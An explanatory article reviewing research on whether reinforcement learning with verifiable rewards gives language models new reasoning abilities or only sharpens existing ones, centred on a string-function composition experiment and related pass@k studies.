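# Does reinforcement learning teach language models new reasoning? The evidence from composing known skills

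## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding good results instead of showing it what to do. Developers of large language models use it late in training, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the outcome. The gains are large, but researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes it produce more often the good answers it could already produce occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening, or reranking, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) describes it as the leading explanation. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which a model learned through RL to combine functions it had learned separately.

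### From next-token training to RL

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries.

Most of a model's training is next-token training, in which developers take existing text and adjust the model's parameters to make each token that came next more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with example answers that the developers have chosen. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model generates the example answers itself from a batch of questions, a program removes the wrong ones, and the developers run next-token training on the rest.

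RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains a model on its own answers. An automatic check compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. After each update, the updated model answers new questions, so the training data change as the model changes. In this debate, the "base model" is the model just before RL began.

A widely used RLVR method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and gives each answer a score, its advantage:

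advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes no learning signal in that round. RFT does not penalize wrong answers, and it usually samples only from the starting model.

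### Counting what a model can solve

The usual score for a model, pass@1, is its success rate on a single try. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

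and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

In a hypothetical benchmark of two problems, the base model solves problem A on 5% of tries and problem B on 1%. After RL, it solves A on 80% of tries and never solves B.

| Tries (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40% |
| 8 | 21% | 50% |
| 32 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Measured on single tries, RL appears to improve the model thirteenfold. But the base model overtakes the RL model at 28 tries, and it could already solve every problem that the RL model solves. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses this pattern to define sharpening and expansion. Training sharpens a model if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls, and expands it if pass@k at large k rises too.

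Nobody knows p for a real problem, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n ≥ k answers, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer.

### What heavy sampling found

This pattern appeared in the paper that introduced GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on mathematics. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. When they compared the two versions over many samples, they found that RL had raised Maj@K, the accuracy of the most common answer in K tries, but not Pass@K. They concluded that RL seemed to be promoting correct answers from among the model's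 existing top candidates without improving its fundamental capabilities.

*DeepSeekMath* also offers a possible reason: the RL stage reused questions from the fine-tuning stage. A later experiment in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* is consistent with this explanation. Pass@32 fell slightly when RL followed fine-tuning on the same questions, but pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RL started directly from the same pretraining checkpoint. So the 2024 result, on one model and two benchmarks, could have come from the order of training rather than from RL itself.

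Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the claim much more broadly. For mathematics, they used models trained with RL directly after pretraining, with no fine-tuning on worked reasoning in between. The base models were Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested these on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested code generation and problems with images, using starting models that had already had some instruction tuning. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small, hard ones, such as AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition.

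The RL models scored higher at k = 1 in every test. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up with and then passed the RL models on every mathematics benchmark, in both model families. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Another RL model, Oat-Zero, started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on AIME24 but still lost the lead. The base models also overtook the RL models on the code and image tests.

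Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on 2,000 competition-level questions. Pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 26.1% after 150 steps and to 42.5% after 450, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 66.3% and then to 64.3%. That three-point loss is small, and when they compared six RL algorithms, some matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six beat it, by at most 1.2 points. The evidence that RL failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it.

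When k is large, a model can get some answers right by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, those it got right on fewer than 5% of tries. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer rested on valid reasoning. Guessed code also rarely passes a set of software tests, and the curves crossed on coding problems as well.

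In these tests, the RL models solved almost no problems that their base models hadn't. One Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems within the sampling budget, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the RL model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own typical answers, but this is weaker evidence because they tested only two problems.

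In distillation, developers train a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested stayed clearly above its base model across the whole range of k. Pass@k can therefore evidently show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR methods elicit no fundamentally new reasoning patterns and leave a model's reasoning bounded by that of its base model. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. On the project page, they deny claiming that RL can never take a model beyond its base, and they leave open whether larger models and more data would change the result.

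*Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds something similar at the level of individual tokens. It compares base and RL models at the points in an answer where their predictions differ most. Even there, the RL model's top token was usually one that the base model already ranked near the top, and RL rarely promoted a token to which the base model gave a very low probability. Bangera and Gupta tracked a model with about a billion parameters through 13 checkpoints of RL. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RL. That seems right for the 94.5% of problems it could solve at the start, but the small rise in pass@256 is, if anything, a hint that RL expanded the set of problems it could solve.

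If RL only sharpens a model, it must do so selectively. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that exaggerating all of the base model's existing preferences, without any RL, did not consistently reproduce RL's gain on AIME problems. Replacing a small number of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices recovered most of the gain.

### Why RL should stop at what a model can sample

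These measurements leave open whether a better training run would come out differently, but *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to expect the pattern. A model's support is the set of correct answers to which it gives some probability. RLVR learns only from answers that the model has sampled. The model never samples a correct answer outside its support, so the check never rewards that answer and training cannot reinforce it.

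The mathematics is simplest for an idealised form of RL that reweights the base model's answers to one question. Let c be the total probability of a correct answer before training, and let β set how strongly training favours reward. Afterwards the probability is

c′ = e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

With c = 0.1 and e^β = 9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 50%. With c = 0, it stays at 0 however large β is. Each correct answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so the proportions among the correct answers do not change.

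This result is limited in two ways. The idealised update can never lower pass@k, so the drops that researchers have measured must come from differences between it and real training. The proof also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all questions. Rewarding an answer to one question can therefore shift the probabilities of answers to another, including answers the model has never sampled.

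The word "never" also needs qualifying, because the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible text therefore has some chance of appearing, and a support in the strict sense excludes nothing. To get around this, Wu and colleagues set a small threshold and count only the answers above it, which they call the empirical support. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the difficulty similarly and considers what share of problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing.

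Whether RL can find an answer then depends on how small its probability is. Yue and colleagues suggest on their project page that, given millions of samples, RL might find an answer with a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but is very unlikely to find one with a chance of 1 in 10 billion. Their own GRPO run used far fewer samples. It had 450 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question, or roughly 230 answers for each of the 2,000 training questions. An answer with a fixed chance of 1 in 10,000 would have had about a 2% chance of appearing at least once.

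Wu and colleagues tested the idea with up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles and games. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a heavily trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, they counted 2,388 problems that both the base model and the RL model solved, 175 that only the base model solved and 48 that only the RL model solved. Every RL model they examined lost more problems than it gained in total. In a separate training run on a set of olympiad problems, the number that only the RL model solved fell from 13 to 5 between steps 30 and 300, while the number that only the base model solved rose from 22 to 61.

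The 48 gains count against the view that RL never adds anything, though some of them may be problems that the base model solves too rarely for the sampling to catch. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average has about a 44% chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. Results from fewer tries are more misleading. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their RL model solved four AIME24 problems that its base model failed to solve in 64 tries. When Yue and colleagues sampled more, the base model solved three of them within 1,024 tries and the fourth after 5,120.

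The same doubt applies to *KARL* (2026), which used RL to train agents that search for information. The trained model did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the base model would catch up with more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a result that is harder to explain as sharpening. A model trained with a modified objective solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither its base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved under heavy sampling.

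The sharpening view is compatible with a few such exceptions, particularly when they come from unusual training methods, but not with a whole class of problems that the base model cannot solve and the RL-trained model solves reliably. The view implies that ordinary RLVR should not enable a model to solve any problem that the base model could not solve with heavy sampling, which an experiment can test.

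## The string-function experiment and what it found

Yuan and colleagues designed their experiment to look for such a class of problems. In a blog post about the work, Yuan, Chen and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started from scratch and learned through RL to beat human experts at Go. RL clearly taught it new strategies. They suspected tests on language models had missed a similar effect because the base models could already solve most of the test problems, which left RL with little to teach.

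Yuan and colleagues define new skills as "novel reasoning strategies that enable models to solve previously unsolvable problems" by systematically combining abilities they already have. Single-try accuracy can show that a model has become better at combining those abilities. Judging whether the problems were previously unsolvable requires the pass@k curves, which Yuan and colleagues also measured.

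Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that once next-token training has taught a model the atomic skills for a task (single operations that the experiment treats as indivisible), RL can teach the model to combine them, provided that the training rewards combining them. This condition is meant to explain an earlier negative result. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but they struggled when a problem needed two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because nothing in the training rewarded combining skills.

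The idea that skills are built from other skills comes from psychology, where John Anderson argued in 1982 that people acquire a new cognitive skill by combining existing ones and then internalising the result. Conway-Smith explains in *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) that practice gradually turns explicit strategies into automatic routines. In ACT-R, Anderson's later computer model of human cognition, two rules that fire in sequence can merge into one that skips the processing in between, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). In the sample answers that Yuan and colleagues print, the language model still writes out the intermediate strings. The parallel with human learning therefore covers combining skills, but not making the combination automatic.

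### A task with invented names

Nobody can be sure what a model learned about ordinary mathematics problems in pretraining, so Yuan and colleagues built a task around 25 functions that change a string of characters. For example, one removes the vowels, another sorts the characters, and another interleaves the string with a second string. Each has a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model can't guess from the name what the function does.

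Each question contains a line of code that applies one or more functions to a given string. The model has to work out the output by reasoning in words, without writing code. A question's level is the number of functions it contains, so a Level 2 question combines two.

Suppose the input is "aab". The function func_16 removes adjacent repeats, and func_14 doubles each character. To work out func_14(func_16(x)), the model must start from the inside:

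1. func_16 turns "aab" into "ab".
2. func_14 turns "ab" into "aabb".

In the opposite order, func_16(func_14(x)), the doubling comes first and gives "aaaabb". Then func_16 removes the repeats, so the answer is "ab". A model can know both functions and still fail if it applies them in the wrong order or stops after one.

### Learning the functions, then combining them

Yuan and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. They chose it because other researchers had found Llama cleaner for RL experiments, with less risk that it had seen test material in pretraining.

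Stage 1 taught the model the individual functions through rejection fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues generated 50,000 single-function problems with random strings of 3 to 10 characters. They showed the model each function's definition and collected ten answers per problem. They dropped the problems the model always got right, along with all the wrong answers, which left about 116,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, they deleted the definitions from the questions, so the model had to learn to reason correctly about a function such as func_16 from its name alone. They call the resulting model the RFT base, and most later comparisons start from it.

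Many of the operations were probably familiar to Llama already, since it could often carry them out when it was given the definition. Stage 1 mostly trained it to link each arbitrary name to an operation and gave it practice in performing that operation.

In Stage 2 the definitions stayed hidden. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained only on problems built from one group, and tested on problems built from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test during Stage 1, but had never practised combining those functions. They ran RL in three versions: on 50,000 single-function problems, on 50,000 two-function problems, and on an even mix of the two. (The training files that Yuan and colleagues released hold 500,000 rows each, ten times the number in the paper.)

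The reward depended only on whether the final string was correct, and the model saw no worked examples of composition. The RL method was GRPO according to the main text, but DAPO, a variant of GRPO, according to the appendix. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and training skipped questions on which all 16 were right or all were wrong. Yuan and colleagues also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

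The training and test functions are slightly less separate than they appear, because some of the 25 functions are duplicates. Two repeat a string n times and differ only in their code, and two others both rotate a string. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the task but kept only 21 functions, dropping those that duplicate another or leave most inputs unchanged. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) kept 24. If a test function had a duplicate in the training group, the model had practised combining the same operation under another name. This could have made some test problems easier, but it can't explain success on problems with more functions than any in training.

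### What the model learned from each kind of reward

Yuan and colleagues tested each model on 256 problems per level. After RL on single functions, the model's accuracy peaked at around 90% on single functions, but stayed below 25% on combinations of two and near zero on combinations of three or more.

Adding two-function problems to the RL raised accuracy on three functions from 5% to around 30%, and on four functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on a problem with more than two. At five functions, its lead over the RFT base fell to about 4 percentage points on a single try. The model therefore learned something it could apply to new functions and, with much less success, to longer chains, rather than merely memorising particular pairs of functions.

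The difference between the two kinds of RL supports the condition in the hypothesis. Both used the same starting model, method and number of problems, but only the one that rewarded combining skills produced a model that could combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on combined tasks also improved individual skills, while training on individual skills prepared models poorly for combined tasks.

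To test whether the two-function problems alone were responsible, Yuan and colleagues trained the RFT base on the same problems using iterative rejection fine-tuning instead of RL. They ran six rounds, with each round's model producing the training answers for the next. Later rounds barely improved on the first.

| Functions combined | Iterative RFT on pairs | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 64% |
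| 3 | 2.6% at most | 27% |

The two-function result is more surprising, because the RFT model had trained on thousands of correct answers to two-function problems, yet it failed on 85% of problems of the same length that used different functions. Correct examples of composition were evidently not enough, at least in this RFT run. RFT and RL used the same problems, but each model trained on answers it had generated itself, and RL also learned from wrong answers. Which of these differences mattered is a separate question.

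The reported accuracies on three functions are slightly inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 5% in their results and call it "near-zero" in their introduction. But the RFT run started from the same model, never exceeded 2.6%, and by their account improved by less than a percentage point. The true starting accuracy was therefore probably closer to 2%, which if anything makes the gain from RL slightly larger.

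A score of 30% on 256 problems could easily shift by about 3 percentage points in either direction depending on which problems were chosen. That is small compared with the gap between RL and RFT. Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### How the mistakes changed

Yuan and colleagues also examined the wrong answers to see what the model was doing differently when it scored higher. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sort answers to three-function problems into five categories. The model being tested could answer correctly, ignore the composition, stop partway through, misread how the functions fit together, or get the structure right but make a mistake on an individual function. They call the last kind an atomic error.

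One of their examples asks for func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) on the string "htoek". Here func_2 removes vowels, func_14 doubles each character, and func_10 alternates between lower and upper case. The correct steps are "htk", then "hhttkk", then "hHtTkK". Three models answered as follows:

- A model trained only with RFT dealt with one function and stopped, giving "hToEk". It also confused func_14 with func_10.
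- The model that had RL on single functions skipped the doubling and gave "hTk".
- The model that had RL on pairs reached "hHtTkK". It first applied func_14 to the original string, with the vowels still in it, then went back and did the steps in the right order, repeating several of them along the way.

The wider counts show the same pattern. The RFT base, the RFT model trained on pairs, and the model trained with RL on single functions ignored the composition in more than half of their answers and misread its structure in more than 35%. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition. It got 28.1% of the answers right, and 55% contained an atomic error. The remaining 17% or so had some structural problem.

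This is good evidence that RL changed how the model approached the problems. The rise in atomic errors is harder to interpret, because the category only includes answers with the right structure. The RFT answer to "htoek" also contained a mistake about an individual function, but it counted as a failure of composition. RL on pairs revealed atomic errors more than it caused them.

The RFT base may have ignored composition so often because Stage 1 had just trained it on about 116,000 answers that each dealt with exactly one function and then stopped. Some of RL's gains may have come from undoing that tendency.

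### How well the model combines functions

The accuracy figures give a rough estimate of a model's success rate per function, which Yuan and colleagues do not calculate. If a model had the same chance s of handling each function correctly, and the steps were independent, its accuracy on n functions would be s^n. An accuracy of 30% on three functions then implies s = 0.30^(1/3), or about 67%.

| Functions combined | Accuracy after RL with pairs | Implied success per function | Accuracy if each step succeeded 90% of the time |
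|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 81% |
| 3 | 30% | 67% | 73% |
| 4 | 15% | 62% | 66% |

The 90% comes from the model that had RL on single functions, so it is a generous benchmark for the others. Even so, if this model had fully learned to compose and erred only on individual functions, it would have scored far higher on chains of three and four functions. RL taught the model to compose, but it does so less reliably as the chain gets longer.

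The failure analysis suggests that most of the shortfall came from carrying out the individual functions, and a smaller part from putting them together. On problems with three functions, about 83% of the answers had the right structure, but only a third of those were correct, which works out to roughly 70% success per function.

Longer strings are a likely cause. Stage 1 used inputs of at most ten characters, but several of the functions lengthen a string, for example by appending its mirror image or putting brackets around each character. By the third step, a model may be working on a string much longer than any it practised on, with brackets or digits as well as letters. Even a model that composes perfectly would make more mistakes on such strings. The estimate can't separate this effect from a weakness in composing, because it treats every step as equally hard.

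### Transfer to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues then asked whether a model that had learned to combine string functions would also do better at a different task. They chose Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, for example, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14. A puzzle's level is how many numbers it gives, starting at two.

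The test compared four models. Three had learned the basic skills of both tasks through RFT, while the fourth had learned only the string functions. None had any RL training on Countdown. The test used 128 problems per level, and each score is an average over 32 answers per problem.

| Basic skills from RFT | RL on string problems | Countdown with 3 numbers | Countdown with 4 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
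| Strings only | One and two functions | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | None | 17% | Near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | One function | 20% | Near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | One and two functions | 35% | 6% |

RL on string combinations doubled the score on three-number puzzles, but only for the model that already had Countdown's basic skills. RL on single functions raised the score by 3 points, which is too small a gain to mean much with 128 problems and no repeated runs. The 15-point gap between the two kinds of RL is harder to attribute to chance, and it rules out the idea that any RL on strings would have helped equally.

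Yuan and colleagues conclude that composition works as a meta-skill, which a model can learn on one task and use on another. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. The string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, whereas Countdown requires a search through possible expressions. RL on pairs may have taught the model something more general, such as to keep working until it has dealt with every part of a question. The long, repetitive answer to the "htoek" problem would fit this explanation. Such persistence would help with Countdown even if the model had learned nothing about composition that carries over. The model without RL also already solved 17% of the three-number puzzles, so the gain there could be due to sharpening.

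In the December 2025 version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues wrote that the model had never trained on any compositional problem in the target task. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they narrowed the claim to say only that it had never trained on such problems with RL. The narrower claim is safer because it is less clear what counts as a single skill in Countdown than in the string task. Even the simplest Countdown puzzle requires a model to choose an operation and fit two numbers to a target.

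Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with real-world reasoning, where skills have less clear boundaries and people combine them in more varied ways. They say the result still needs testing in mathematics, programming and science. They claim only that having the atomic skills before RL began was enough in this experiment, not that it is necessary, and they leave open whether RL could teach both the functions and their combination from scratch.

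## Whether the gain is a new skill or a rare one made common

Single-try scores can't show whether RL taught the model something new or only made it more reliable at what it could already do. Yuan and colleagues therefore sampled up to 1,024 answers to each test problem and plotted pass@k separately for each level, to find out what the RFT base could have solved with more tries.

### The curves at each level

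On problems with one or two functions, the RL model trained on single functions and pairs starts well ahead of the RFT base, which catches up as k grows. Yue and colleagues found the same narrowing in mathematics. On Levels 3 to 6, the gap widens as k grows. At Level 5, the RL model leads by 4 percentage points at k = 1 and by about 25 at k = 1,024. The model that had RL only on single functions stayed close to the RFT base at almost every level, so the widening isn't a general effect of more RL.

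Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers saw a "reranking illusion" because they averaged over easy and hard problems. On a hypothetical benchmark of 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, RL's lead on the easy problems shrinks from 50 points at one try to zero at 1,024 tries, while its lead on the hard ones grows from 4 points to 25. The overall lead falls from about 45 points to 2.5, which hides the growing lead on the hard problems.

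The illusion can explain why the RL models' lead shrinks, but not why the base models overtook them in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. An average of positive leads cannot be negative, so RL must have made correct answers rarer on some of those problems.

The RFT base's curve is low at Level 5, but not zero. The RL model's curve ends at roughly 30%, which leaves about 5% for the RFT base, or around a dozen of the 256 problems. The RL model solved about 5% on a single try, so the RFT base needed roughly a thousand tries to match one try by the RL model.

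If RL only made a rare ability common, the gap between the trained model and the base model would also widen with more tries, up to a point. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The gap is about 10 percentage points at one try and about 90 at 1,024 tries, but it almost disappears by 50,000. Yuan and colleagues accept that any reasonable model would solve everything with unlimited tries, and they chose about 1,000 as a practical limit.

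However, some of the RFT base's rare successes may not involve composition. One function removes the last character only if the string has an odd length, and another removes anything that isn't a letter. Both often leave a string unchanged, so a model can skip them and still get the right answer. Reading the correct answers, as Yue and colleagues did for GSM8K, would show how often this happened.

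The Level 2 curve is the best evidence of how RL produced the gain. RL rewarded answers to problems with at most two functions, and the RFT base could already solve most problems of that length given enough tries. That fits the support argument that RL can only reinforce answers the model already samples. But the widening gap appeared on longer problems, which RL never rewarded. RL seems to have expanded what the model could do on those problems by making correct answers to short ones more likely.

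### What Llama may already have known

The meaningless names hide what each function does, but the questions still nest function calls in ordinary Python notation, which would have been in Llama's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* that this makes it hard to tell whether RL taught the model to compose or amplified a pattern from pretraining.

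Stage 1 trained Llama only on single functions. Llama may have been able to evaluate nested functions before then, lost the habit during Stage 1, and regained it through RL. The experiment itself would then have partly caused the low starting scores.

Other studies have also found that RL can restore performance lost during supervised fine-tuning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models worse at problems unlike their training examples. RL then recovered up to 99% of the lost performance in Qwen-2.5-7B and up to 85% in Llama-3.2-11B. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports a similar recovery, but only when RL started from a fine-tuning checkpoint within a certain range.

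Two of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons bear on this possibility. RL on single functions did not restore composition, but that training didn't reward composing. The RFT run on pairs is more informative. If Llama's ability to compose had only been suppressed, training on thousands of correct two-function answers should have partly restored it, yet the model reached only 15% on new pairs. This counts against the simplest version of the suppression explanation, but suppression remains possible because RFT may be bad at restoring composition for the same reason it is bad at teaching it.

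Yuan and colleagues don't report testing the original Llama, before Stage 1, on nested problems with the definitions in the prompt, though this control would be easy to run. If Llama solved a third of the three-function problems, RL probably restored much of an ability that the model had before Stage 1. If it solved almost none, it would be hard to argue that Stage 1 had suppressed an existing ability.

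### A model with a known history

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided both doubts by training a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves. Their task is a rewriting game with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three replacement strings, and no two letters share a string. In one version, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd", and "s" can become "iq". An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction replaces a string with its letter.

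In pretraining, the model was trained on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the RL stage, it was given a string expanded from one letter and had to contract it back to that letter, writing out each step. For example, it could contract "ndiq" to "qiq", then "qs", then "a". The model received a reward if it used the right format and ended on the right letter.

It also had to finish within 256 tokens. At the easiest level, a solution made of single contractions fits. Each further level needs one more contraction, so the model can only solve harder problems by taking shortcuts, of which there are two valid kinds:

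- A macro contraction merges successive steps, such as going from "nds" straight to "a" without writing "qs".
- A parallel contraction carries out independent steps at once, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs".

The pretraining data contained neither.

Early in RL, the model's correct solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Macro contractions started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single ones by about 12,500, while parallel contractions came later. By the end, the model had used most of its macro contractions at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a repertoire. This resembles the merging of rules in ACT-R more closely than the string experiment does.

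On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 tries per problem, and the RL model later solved problems at both levels within 16 tries. Each level had only 16 problems, but 16,384 straight failures at one level still imply an average success rate below about 1 in 5,000. In this case, we also know what the pretraining data contained.

The pretrained model had seen every rule it needed, though, and with a higher token limit it might have solved some of these problems one contraction at a time. RL taught it a shorter way to solve them, which isn't quite the same as making unsolvable problems solvable.

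Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied the pretraining data through a weight, ρ, that favours contractions wherever both kinds of move are possible. With three possible expansions and one possible contraction, raising ρ from 1 to 4 raises the chance of a contraction from 1/4 to 4/7. A higher ρ therefore puts more contractions, and longer runs of them, in the pretraining data. After pretraining with a low ρ, RL never reliably produced shortcuts.

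To test whether the number of contractions or their occurrence in runs mattered, they built a dataset with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. A model trained on it behaved much like the one trained at ρ = 1. The model needed practice at applying several rules in succession, as well as frequent exposure to each rule, and that practice gave RL something to compress.

Finally, they ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. Supervised fine-tuning taught it made-up symbols for the gates and how to remove one gate at a time. RL then rewarded the model for reaching the correct final answer within 128 tokens.

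The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but few of the larger ones, even in 1,024 tries. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels in 16 tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step and found that each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

They also counted how often the RL model applied particular shortcuts correctly. In the table, ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

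| Shortcut | Required during RL | Correct uses in test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y ⊕ NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third row shows that the model could extend a shortcut to a related case. The last row is a textbook law of logic that was very likely in Qwen's pretraining data, so the zero suggests that RL wasn't just bringing out everything Qwen had learned about circuits. However, the fine-tuning on single gates may have suppressed shortcuts that Qwen would otherwise have used. The string experiment has the same weakness, and only the rewriting game avoids it.

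### Why RL did better than copying correct answers

RFT also fell behind RL in the rewriting game, even though both methods used the same kinds of problems and the same number of answers per problem. RFT improved quickly and then levelled off. The RFT model tried plenty of shortcuts, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. But many of those shortcuts were invalid, and the invalid share stayed high throughout training. After RL, invalid shortcuts were rare, although the reward never checked the intermediate steps.

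Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers, which GRPO uses and RFT throws away. Suppose the model gives G answers to a question and n of them are correct. The advantage formula gives each correct answer √((G − n)/n) and each wrong one −√(n/(G − n)). Now take any habit, such as a particular invalid shortcut, that appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the answers that show the habit gives GRPO's approximate push on it:

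push = √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The push is positive if the habit is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, and negative if it is less common.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the habit appears in 3 of those 4 and in 11 of the 12 wrong ones, the bracket is 0.75 − 0.92, or about −0.17, and the push is about −1.2, so GRPO makes the habit less likely. RFT trains the model to reproduce the four correct answers, three of which contain the habit.

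The contrast is a little smaller than it looks, because RFT should also make the habit slightly rarer. The habit appeared in 14 of the 16 original answers (88%) and in 75% of the ones RFT keeps. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and tiny updates, RFT and RL would push the model in the same direction. But in practice, RFT repeatedly trains the model to copy a limited set of answers, without penalizing the bad habits in them.

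This could explain the RFT result in the string experiment. The error there is stopping after one function, which still gives the right answer when the other function changes nothing. RFT would train the model on those correct answers, while GRPO would also penalize the many wrong answers that stopped early. Yuan and colleagues' RFT model still ignored the composition in more than half of its answers. Running RL on the string task without a penalty for wrong answers would test the explanation.

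### Longer chains and new structures

A model that can evaluate f(g(x)) from the inside out can evaluate f(g(h(x))) by repeating the procedure once more. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, therefore distinguish length generalization (solving larger problems than those in training) from compositional generalization (building an unfamiliar structure at a familiar size). They argue that earlier work, including Yuan and colleagues', conflates the two.

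The criticism is mostly fair, though the string task doesn't consist only of chains. Yuan and colleagues print one problem that applies func_7 to the input and func_2 to a separate string, then joins the results. But they report a single score for each level, so we can't tell whether RL helped with new structures or only with longer chains.

Park and colleagues tested the two abilities separately on Countdown. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. The trained models could generalize to longer puzzles, solving 68% to 75% of those with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six within 32 tries.

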